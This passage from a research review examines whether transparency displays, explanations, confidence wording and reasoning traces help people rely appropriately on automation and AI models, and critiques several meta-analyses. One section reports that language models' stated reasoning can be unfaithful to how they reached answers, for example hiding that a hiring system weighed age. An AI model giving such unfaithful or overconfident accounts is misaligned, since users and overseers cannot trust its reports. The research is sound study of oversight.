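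More recently, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people videos of real commutes each morning and evening for three days. Graphics in the videos showed the car's uncertainty about pedestrians, other vehicles and what the pedestrians would do next. The researchers measured trust, perceived safety and workload. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) had focused on similar outcomes, along with situation awareness. Because people watching a video cannot take over the car, the 2025 study does not test the safety gains found in earlier simulator experiments.

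Repeated sessions do address a weakness of those experiments, in which each driver spent at most a few hours with the automation and met failures far more often than she would on the road. Seppelt and Lee's drives each contained up to 44 failures. They expect their display to be more useful on real roads, because drivers whose cruise control rarely fails will neglect it more and have a greater need for a reminder. Kunze and colleagues, however, doubt that people would keep making the effort to watch a display in a car that performs safely, and cite earlier research in which people who monitored one for a long time missed changes in it. Both could be right, because people who have stopped paying attention benefit most from a reminder but are unlikely to notice a silent display on the dashboard.

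## Explanations from machine-learning and language models

The designers of the Recommender knew every step of its calculation, so they could choose which steps to display. A machine-learning model learns its rules from examples, and often even its developers cannot follow them. Computer scientists in a field called explainable AI have therefore built tools that explain a model's answers. Like the designers of transparent displays for robots and drones, they hoped that users who saw the reasons would accept good advice and reject bad advice.

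### A maintenance adviser

Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) combined the two fields in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*. Their decision aid estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing. It started as a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the sensor readings. The original model had thousands of trees and 68 features, or inputs. The researchers cut the features to five for each component and worked out the displayed weights from engineering principles instead of taking them from the model.

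Twenty-four chemical-engineering students each judged 48 cases, 12 with each of four displays. The basic display had the aid's estimate, a diagram of the system, graphs of the sensor readings and a table for converting the readings into probabilities. The other displays added a graph of each feature's weight, if-then rules for the most heavily weighted features, or both.

The aid was wrong in eight cases, two with each display. In four, it used a feature that the imaginary company's guidelines did not allow. In the other four, it gave too much weight to a reading that was too close to a threshold to be reliable. Both kinds of mistake were in the aid's rationale, which the fuller displays revealed.

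The displays did not significantly affect how accurately or quickly the students judged the components, or how often they accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. They also did not significantly affect trust, workload or confidence. Rajabiyazdi and colleagues reported no evidence for the common belief that a rationale improves reliance.

That result does not show that a rationale has no effect. With the feature weights, the odds of accepting correct advice were about 1.6 times as high as with the basic display (p = 0.07). The odds of rejecting wrong advice were about 1.4 times as high, but each student saw only two wrong estimates per display. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.4, so the weights could have helped a good deal or done some harm.

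The rationale also had little chance to help in this task, because the researchers had trained the students to read five sensor values, compare each with its threshold, average the resulting probabilities and choose the most likely state. Students who did this had their own answer to compare with the aid's, so they did not need to know how the aid had reached its answer. In the Australian task, by contrast, the fuller display did some of the arithmetic for the participants.

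### Prices, incomes and reviews

Between 2018 and 2021, computer scientists ran larger experiments with simpler tasks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people across four experiments estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. This formula added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

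People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw no formula, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it could not account for how little a third bathroom adds to a home for one or two people. Participants who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not (p = 0.003). The result recurred in a second experiment with prices scaled down to match the rest of the country.

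In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the price less, unless they also saw the message, in which case they did about as well as everyone else.

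Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the formula overloaded people, who then failed to notice the odd number of bathrooms. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature formula, which is short. The researchers had left out the eight-feature version because the number of features had seemed to make little difference to whether people caught the mistakes. If overload were the cause, eight features should have done more harm than two. Perhaps the formula instead made the high price look justified by showing that each bathroom adds $350,000, while people who saw only the price may have wondered where it came from. The message would help under either explanation, because it points to the feature that the model handles badly.

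*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared explanations with confidence scores. Participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw the prediction of a model built from decision trees and chose which answer to keep. The model was right on 75% of these cases, and participants working alone were right on 65%.

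As the researchers had hoped, people who saw the model's confidence scores switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, but not when it was lower. Their final answers were no more accurate, however. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cases hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence.

Unlike the pilots with the icing aid, these participants could not gain by simply rejecting low-confidence advice. When a question has two possible answers, a well-calibrated model's confidence in the answer it gives is never below 50%, because otherwise it would give the other one. Rejecting the model's answer therefore helped only if the participant had information that the model lacked.

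Zhang and colleagues then replaced the scores with a bar chart showing how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, raised or lowered the prediction. The chart did not lead people to rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right, and it did not improve their accuracy. Only nine people saw the chart, so this part of the study could have detected only a very large effect.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) made a more demanding comparison with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, presented at a conference in 2021. Earlier studies had found that explanations improve decisions, but they usually used a model that was much better than the people. For example, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with help, while the model alone reached 87%. Anything that persuaded people to agree with the model would have improved their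 score, and letting the model decide would have improved it further.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. They received advice from versions of RoBERTa, a language model that classifies text but does not generate it. For the reviews, a tool highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. No tool could produce sensible explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers wrote them, drawing on a textbook.

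On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when the model gave only its answer and confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The Australian researchers found the same shift towards agreement.

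The book reviews were an exception. When the model misjudged a book review, people were about five percentage points more accurate if they saw an explanation than if they saw only the model's confidence. Most of these mistakes were on reviews that people easily judged correctly by themselves, so the highlighted words may have shown them that the model had misread something obvious.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for the model's two most likely answers whenever it was unsure. People agreed with the model less when its confidence was low, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting the model helped only when they could also work out the right answer.

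### Answers from language models

Since then, researchers have turned to large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. The earlier models showed an explanation only if a designer had added one, but language models normally give reasons along with their answers, and those answers can express uncertainty in words instead of percentages.

People respond strongly to the phrase that introduces an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

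| Phrase introducing the answer | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People treated "I would answer it's" like a claim to be fairly sure, although the phrase doesn't express any level of certainty. A model that leaves out its doubts will therefore seem more confident than it is. People nearly always rejected answers that followed "I'm not sure". If such answers are right more than half the time, a reader who knows nothing about the subject would do better to accept them. The percentages rise in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase, so they are rough.

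Experiments on how language models should express uncertainty, including one by Kim and colleagues (2024), have had mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some kinds of uncertainty information help people rely on a language model appropriately and others do not.

Kim and colleagues first asked 16 people to think aloud while answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. The participants took long explanations as a reason for trust and contradictions as a warning, and they asked for sources. The researchers then tested each feature in an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search tool built on language models, to control whether each response was correct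 and whether it included an explanation or clickable sources.

Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on correct answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when there was no explanation. That finding is less certain because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

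The benefit of sources depends on their quality and on whether people read them. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people rarely clicked on the links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people scrutinise language models in real conversations, refers to evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people also overestimate how accurate language models are when they see the models' usual explanations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question, so explanations may discourage checking as well as encourage agreement.

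### Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent models work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. These texts often include false starts and corrections, which could reveal that an answer is unreliable when a polished explanation would not. DeepSeek R1 makes the whole text available, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people who have information the model lacks. They had 752 people decide whether to hire job candidates, with advice from a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A formula combining scores for education, experience and personality fit determined the right answer. The model never received the score for personality fit, which mattered most. Participants saw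 that score for the second 20 candidates but not the first 20, and the researchers told them that the model lacked it.

Participants made their own decision before seeing each recommendation. One group then saw only the recommendation, while the others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, without the extra score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
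| Agreement with the model, with the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having the extra score (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The reasoning led people to agree with the model more often, even when they knew it was missing the most important fact, and they gained less from having that fact. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. However, part of the difference in the last row comes from the first 20 candidates. The model was the better judge of these, so the reasoning made people slightly more accurate, which left them less room to improve. The rise in agreement for the second 20 candidates is clearer evidence of harm.

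The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference, perhaps because of how the researchers prepared it. They rewrote Gemini's text as three arguments for its final recommendation, and kept only the first in the brief version. Participants may therefore have seen few of the doubts in the original.

Stating a reason made people more careful in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, probably because the reason named a hazard they could compare with the commander's messages. Gemini had no information about personality fit, so its reasoning could not give participants anything to compare with the score.

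In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people who could not easily check the answer themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for judging correctly whether each answer was right. One group saw only the answers, and each of the other four also saw one kind of supporting text. The values of d′ and c in the table are approximate, calculated from the group averages.

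| Text shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. People who saw the full reasoning text accepted more correct answers than people who saw none, but the same share of wrong ones. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw only the answer (47%, compared with 42% for the full text). The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion better, since people who read it accepted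 more correct and more wrong answers.

The researchers recommend giving arguments for and against each answer, the only approach that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in their data. The idea is promising, but the evidence is weak. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between 47% and 54% is about one standard error, and they report no significance tests. An earlier, larger test of two-sided explanations by Bansal and colleagues found no overall gain in accuracy.

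The study also found by accident that confusing reasoning was a sign of a bad answer and that people responded to it sensibly, which may be a more useful finding. Participants rated whether each text had helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. A tidy summary could remove this sign, which might be one reason why the summary helped people's judgement less than the full text, although that difference is also small enough to be chance.

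A model's full reasoning can be harder to follow than a summary or a later explanation. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each read one of four kinds of reasoning with a model's answers. On average, they rated their understanding of DeepSeek R1's original text at 3.5, and of summaries, explanations written afterwards and reasoning that the researchers had verified at 4.3 to 4.6. The verified reasoning also took less mental effort to read than the original text.

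Readers may miss mistakes even in reasoning they can follow. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment with deliberately flawed reasoning, in which people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's final answer. People who agreed with the answer and trusted the model more found fewer of the errors, perhaps because they had less reason to look for them.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

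Language models also raise a problem that the earlier displays did not have. Those displays could be confusing or incomplete, and the aid could be wrong, but researchers had built them to show the actual reasons for the advice. When the Recommender's graph had no storm symbol, the calculation had left out the storm, and the apartment formula on the screen was the model itself. Any mistake an operator found in the displayed reasoning was therefore a mistake in the aid.

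A language model generates its explanation as it does the rest of its text, by producing words that are likely to fit, so the explanation may not describe the process that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes that process. If the Recommender were a language model, its explanation might mention the storm when the storm had not affected its choice, or omit the storm when it had. A student who compared the explanation with the map could then check whether the two matched, but not whether the explanation described how the Recommender made its choice.

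The explainable-AI tools of the late 2010s fall somewhere in between. Bansal and colleagues' experiment highlighted words using a method that approximates how the model behaves near a particular case, so the highlights could be inaccurate, but they depended on the model's actual behaviour. For language models, Kim and colleagues define an explanation as details that support the answer, whether or not those details played any part in producing it.

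Palod and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 onwards, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), that found reasoning text to be an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer. Other work they cite found that whether the reasoning is correct is only loosely connected to whether the answer is, so a model can give the right answer after bad reasoning or the wrong one after plausible reasoning.

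Their own experiment tested whether readers can tell if an explanation describes how an AI reached its answer. DeepSeek R1 produced all the answers, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, so the arguments could not describe how R1 had reached its answers. In 83% of cases, participants nonetheless said that the arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for R1's own reasoning text.

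An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a model gives a valid proof, the reader can accept the result regardless of how the model found it. Faithfulness matters when the reader uses the explanation to judge the model, for example to check whether a hiring system took a candidate's age into account. An unfaithful explanation that lists only acceptable reasons is no evidence that the system ignored age.

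### Making a check cheaper than the task

An explanation is most useful when it lets someone check an answer with less effort than working it out would take. In one question, Kim and colleagues asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each square held twice as many as the one before. The answer is 2 to the power of 360, because a Go board has 361 points. A model that confused Go with chess would use 64 squares. If its explanation gives the number of squares, a reader who plays Go can see the mistake at once, but if the model gives only the final number, she has to redo the problem.

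The same explanation does not help a reader who knows nothing about Go. She needs a source, such as a link to the rules, that takes less time to read than to find. This is probably why sources helped people reject wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment while explanations did not. The model's own explanation can repeat its mistake, which a source written by someone else usually will not do.

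Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. Accepting every answer then wastes an average of six minutes per answer.

| What the person does | Time it takes | Share of errors it catches | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redoes the task | 20 minutes | All | 6 minutes |
| Reads the model's explanation | 2 minutes | 20% | 1.2 minutes |
| Opens a relevant source | 1 minute | 80% | 4.8 minutes |

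With these invented figures, only opening the source saves more time than it takes. A person who ignores the explanation, or who accepts the answer without redoing the task, is therefore behaving sensibly. Many of the experiments offered participants no option like the one in the last row. The apartment formula was quick to read but did not identify the mistake, and the feature weights in the maintenance task gave students more to read without sparing them the calculation.

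Checking sources also becomes less worthwhile as models improve. If only one answer in a hundred is wrong, opening the source takes a minute but saves only about half a minute on average, so it isn't worth doing unless a mistake would waste much more than an hour. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study saw a wrong answer half the time, so they had far more reason to read critically than someone using a model that is usually right.

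## What reviews and meta-analyses find

Experiments on transparency have produced conflicting results, and most are small, so several researchers have tried to combine them. Four main syntheses appeared between 2020 and 2023, and three were broadly favourable to transparency. In the fourth, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Rajabiyazdi found little evidence that transparency generally improves performance. The syntheses reached different conclusions largely because the reviewers chose, grouped and combined the experiments differently.

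### Four syntheses

Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft published a narrative review of five studies in 2020. Bhaskara had concluded in a 2017 report that an aid's reasons helped operators but that too much information could hurt them. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the 2020 review found emerging evidence that transparency makes people use automation more accurately, and some sign that it improves situation awareness. One of the five studies also found a possible increase in workload, measured by pupil size. Performance did not rise consistently with the amount of information.

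Van de Merwe and colleagues carried out a systematic review of peer-reviewed experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work and were published between January 2000 and January 2021. Their search returned 1,575 different articles, of which 17 qualified, all published in 2014 or later. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without expertise in the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

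A 2023 review by Sargent, Walters and Wickens covered 81 studies and pooled some of the results statistically. Other researchers cite it as evidence that transparency makes people use automation more accurately without taking more time or effort. Rajabiyazdi describes the review's statistical claims as partial and notes that it does not specify its basis for comparing the studies.

*The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) included only randomised experiments that disclosed information about the automation and fitted one of three predefined comparisons. Of the 46 experiments that qualified, 30 measured task performance, and 10 went into the first pooled comparison.

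| Synthesis | Evidence | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft | 5 studies | Narrative, organised around the SAT model | More accurate use of automation, perhaps better awareness, a possible workload cost |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 studies | Direction of each result, grouped by type of task | Better awareness and performance without added workload, when people judge proposals or supervise |
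| Sargent, Walters and Wickens | 81 studies | Partly statistical | Favourable overall |
| Rajabiyazdi | 46 experiments, 10 in the first comparison | Statistical pooling of task performance | Little evidence of a general principle |

The three favourable syntheses do not independently confirm one another, because they drew on a small literature. Much of it came from the US Army's laboratory and its SAT model. Eight of the 17 studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used that model.

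### Counting results

Van de Merwe and colleagues gave each study an arrow for each outcome, pointing up, down or, if there was no effect, sideways. They then sorted the studies by what the participants had to do.

| Participants' role | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the automation's proposals | 6 | Better decisions in three of four studies; mixed response times | One study, with conflicting results | No change |
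| Supervising and intervening | 5 | Mostly better | Same or better | Lower in three studies, higher in one |
| Only watching | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Higher in one study, lower in another |

Statisticians call this method vote counting. Its main weakness is that a small experiment often misses a real effect, and the reviewer then counts it as a vote for no effect. If a fuller display improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations, and ten teams each test it on two groups of 25 people, only about three teams will find a significant improvement. A reviewer who counts votes will see seven null results and three positive ones, although pooling the same data would give an average effect of about 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

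The same weakness may make the effect of transparency on workload look better than it is. If the display raised workload by 0.4 standard deviations, about seven of the ten experiments would report no significant increase, and the reviewer might conclude that the information did not add to workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues' count is still some evidence against a large and general increase, because several studies found that workload fell, and small experiments would hardly ever find significant reductions if every display made the work harder.

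Summarizing results with arrows also hides what the researchers measured. One of the two studies with higher workload found that people looked at the display for longer at a time, which shows they were reading it but not necessarily that they were strained. In the other, the increase came mainly from the NASA-TLX physical demand scale, and the researchers thought participants had experienced the extra reading as physical effort. A third study used two workload questionnaires but did not report results from either.

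Measures of situation awareness have a similar problem. In one experiment with a helicopter crew's mission planner, transparency raised SAGAT scores but not scores on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which people rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that SART mostly reflects confidence, so the SAGAT result is better evidence. An arrow showing the direction of an effect does not convey that judgement.

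Summaries of the same experiment can disagree about whether transparency helped. Van de Merwe and colleagues include an Australian experiment with the Recommender among those in which transparency improved decisions. This appears to be Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment, the only one in the series early enough for the review's search. Tatasciore and colleagues, from the same Australian group, later wrote that transparency in that experiment made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. The two summaries may differ because they compare different pairs of displays.

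Some of the 17 studies reported full statistics and others reported almost none, so Van de Merwe and colleagues could not make a proper quantitative comparison and used vote counting instead.

### The average effect and the next system

A meta-analysis pools effect sizes instead of counting how many effects are statistically significant. Rajabiyazdi calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the means of two conditions in standard deviations, for each experiment. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

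Rajabiyazdi then averaged the effects with a random-effects model, as Loft's group did for its own experiments. Each experiment gets the weight

w = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the variance due to sampling a limited number of people and τ² is the variance of the true effects between experiments. When τ² is large, a big experiment counts only a little more than a small one, because even a perfect measurement of one display reveals little about the others. If τ is 0.40, for example, an experiment with 100 people per group gets only about 1.3 times the weight of one with 30 per group.

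The average can mislead a designer if the true effects vary a lot. Suppose that ten experiments give a mean d of 0.30 in favour of transparency, with a standard error of 0.15 and a between-study spread, τ, of 0.40. These invented numbers produce two intervals:

| Interval | Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval | 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.59 | The average effect across systems like these |
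| 95% prediction interval | 0.30 ± 2.31 × √(0.40² + 0.15²) | −0.69 to 1.29 | The effect in one new system |

The multiplier 2.31 comes from the t distribution with eight degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of experiments. It is larger than 1.96 because ten experiments give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The confidence interval lies just above zero, so transparency appears to improve performance on average. But the prediction interval, which covers the effect a company might see in its own system, includes large benefits and large harms. On these figures, there is about a one in four chance that adding transparency would make performance worse.

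More data of the same kind would not help the company much. With 100 such experiments, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.21 to 0.39, but the prediction interval would still run from about −0.50 to 1.10. To narrow the prediction interval, researchers would have to find out which features of the display, task or people make the effect larger or smaller.

The example also shows how easily a conclusion about the average can change. Because there are only ten experiments, some statisticians would use a multiplier of 2.26 for the confidence interval, which would widen it to −0.04 to 0.64. The reviewer would then conclude from the same data that transparency has no proven benefit on average.

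### Why the Toronto analysis was less favourable

Rajabiyazdi writes of the ten experiments in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that "we cannot conclude that, on average, transparency intervention improves task performance" in comparable studies. An uncertain average is compatible with clear benefits in some systems, so this result does not show that transparency has no effect, and it does not contradict a review that found mostly positive effects.

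One reason for the difference is that Rajabiyazdi tried to isolate what each added type of information contributes. Van de Merwe and colleagues' 17 studies all used cumulative displays, which make the separate contributions hard to tell apart. Rajabiyazdi grouped experiments by whether they disclosed one, two, or more than two extra types of information, and the ten pooled experiments all disclosed one. They could show a smaller effect than a comparison between the simplest and fullest displays even if each addition helped a little.

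However, Rajabiyazdi's grouping depends on how many types of information the researchers added, not on which types. The original display might already show one type of information or eight. Adding the reason for a recommendation counts as one type, and adding the age of the report behind it might too. In Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, adding the reason reduced acceptance of wrong advice, and then adding the report's age raised it again. A meta-analysis that pooled two such changes would find a modest average and a wide spread, but neither figure would show that the two additions had opposite effects.

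Rajabiyazdi also looked for differences between tasks that might explain the spread. People did one task in six of the ten experiments, two tasks in two, and several in the other two. Eight of the ten required about the same level of skill, and each of the other levels had only one experiment. These groups are too small to show where transparency helps and where it harms. The published papers also left out other details that might matter, such as how flexibly the experimenters could apply the display.

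The number of performance experiments drops from 30 to ten because some belonged in the other comparisons and some papers reported their results incompletely, selectively or in a form that Rajabiyazdi could not convert into an effect size. Researchers often give full statistics for a significant difference but write only that another was "not significant", so excluding incomplete reports can make an average look too favourable.

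Publication bias, in which researchers or journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones, works in the same direction. Suppose a display has a true effect of d = 0.2, many teams test it with 25 people per group, and only significant improvements are published. The published experiments would show an average d of about 0.7, because with so few people an observed effect has to be about that large to be significant.

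Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias or assessed the quality of the studies when presenting the analysis. Correcting for any bias would probably lower the average and further weaken the evidence for a general benefit. The usual check is a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the average, and a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some studies were not published. But ten studies are too few for a gap to be convincing, especially when their true effects differ.

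Van de Merwe and colleagues exposed their review to the same problem by excluding technical reports and other work that was not peer reviewed, which is how military and nuclear laboratories publish many of their experiments. Including reports can introduce errors, though, as the reversed scores in Vogl and colleagues' Army report show.

According to the abstract of Rajabiyazdi's talk to TORCHI, a Toronto society for research on human-computer interaction, different ways of implementing transparency have led to contradictory results even in similar contexts. This is probably the most useful conclusion for designers, because evidence that one display worked does not necessarily apply to another display for the same job.

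### Explained advice from machine-learning models

Researchers have also combined experiments on advice from machine-learning models, which had more participants. The results depend heavily on what explained advice is compared with. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, for instance, people with explained advice did better than people working alone, but not better than people who saw only the model's answer and confidence.

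Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people made better decisions with explained advice than without any help. Adding explanations to the advice had no significant effect on performance, so the gain seems to have come from the advice itself.

Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, reached a similar conclusion for classification tasks, where people sort cases into categories. Performance improved with explained advice, but the explanations were not the main cause. In a larger analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled results from 4,589 participants and compared explained advice with unaided decisions. That comparison can show whether such systems are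 worth having, but not what the explanation adds, because the unaided group lacked the model's answer as well as the explanation.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with an AI system against whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combinations did worse, with a Hedges' g (a version of d corrected for small samples) of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07. Losses appeared mainly in tasks where people made decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. Whether the system explained its answers made no significant difference.

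Advice can help people even when they and the model together do worse than the better of the two alone. For example, if a person who is right 65% of the time reaches 72% with help from a model that is right 75% of the time, the result counts as a loss by this measure. Such losses suggest that people often fail to recognise when to overrule a model and when to defer to it, which is the skill that explanations should improve.

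*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a 2026 paper, offers a possible reason why explanations made so little difference. It reanalysed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' result and found that most omitted features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether each decision was right. Studies that gave both explanations and this feedback tended to find that people and AI together did better than the better of the two alone, while those that gave explanations without feedback tended to find the opposite.

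Feedback could plausibly have this effect, because people need to see many outcomes before they know which of the features listed in an explanation accompany a wrong answer. But feedback does not guarantee better checking, since the Australian students usually received it and still caught no more mistakes with the fuller display. The reanalysis also compared different studies, and those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The researchers call the result tentative and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

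### Explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mostly about systems that do not generate text or images. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), which, when squared, means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the relationship moderate in their abstract but weak in their analysis, and weak is correct by the scale they cite.

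Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that about 78% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between studies instead of sampling error. I² depends partly on how large the studies are, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the results differ widely. The between-study variance, τ², was only 0.009, which implies a 95% prediction interval of roughly 0 to 0.4. A new study of the same kind would therefore probably find a weak positive relationship, or none.

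These figures cannot show that explanations cause trust. Atf and Lewis excluded studies that did not report statistics such as correlations and composite reliability, a measure of whether several survey questions agree. Researchers typically use composite reliability in surveys that ask the same people how explainable a system seems and how much they trust it, and someone who likes a system may rate it highly on both. Experiments that randomly give explanations to some people avoid this problem, but Atf and Lewis do not separate the two kinds of study.

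Atf and Lewis say that 30 of the 90 studies in their sample measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, which raises questions because these methods seldom yield a correlation. They also give two different sets of statistics for the same random-effects average, with z-values of 17.1 and 7.7. The estimate is close to 0.2 in both, but its narrow confidence interval suggests more certainty than the data support. They found little sign of publication bias in their funnel plot.

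These findings do not show whether trust became better calibrated. To test that, a meta-analysis would have to pool the effects on accepting correct advice separately from the effects on rejecting wrong advice, as Loft's group did.

### When no difference means no cost

The claim that transparency adds no workload appears throughout this literature, usually because a test found no significant difference, as with the ship navigators in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. But the squad-robot experiment showed that a non-significant difference does not necessarily rule out a substantial increase.

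In one counterexample, Bond tested three levels of transparency in a simulated fishing task with autonomous systems. Participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased, while their fishing performance and situation awareness stayed about the same.

Researchers who want to show that a display has no meaningful disadvantage need an equivalence test. This test starts from the assumption that two displays differ by at least some important amount, which the data must rule out, whereas an ordinary test starts from the assumption that they are equal until the data show otherwise.

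Suppose researchers decide in advance that the smallest change in workload that matters, called the margin, is five points on the NASA-TLX. They then run two one-sided tests, one to show that the fuller display raises workload by less than five points and one to show that it lowers workload by less than five. Passing both at the 5% level means the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. If only an increase would matter, the first test is enough and is called a non-inferiority test.

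Choosing the margin is the hardest part, because it requires a judgement about the job. Researchers could base it on how many points separate an easy shift from one in which operators begin to miss alarms. If they set it at 15 points, they can easily conclude, wrongly, that a tiring display adds no meaningful workload.

The test also takes many more people than most of these experiments had. If scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, roughly as they did with the squad robot, and the displays truly do not differ, researchers would need about 143 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point increase. Ruling out a five-point change in either direction would take about 200 per group. Researchers need far fewer people if each person uses both displays. If people's scores with the two displays correlate at 0.7, about 45 people would be enough to rule out the increase.

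The measure must also be able to detect a change. If every participant rates every display as moderately demanding, the confidence interval will be narrow and the researchers will declare the displays equivalent, whether or not they are. Researchers can guard against this by including a condition known to make the task harder, such as the complex traffic in the navigator experiment.

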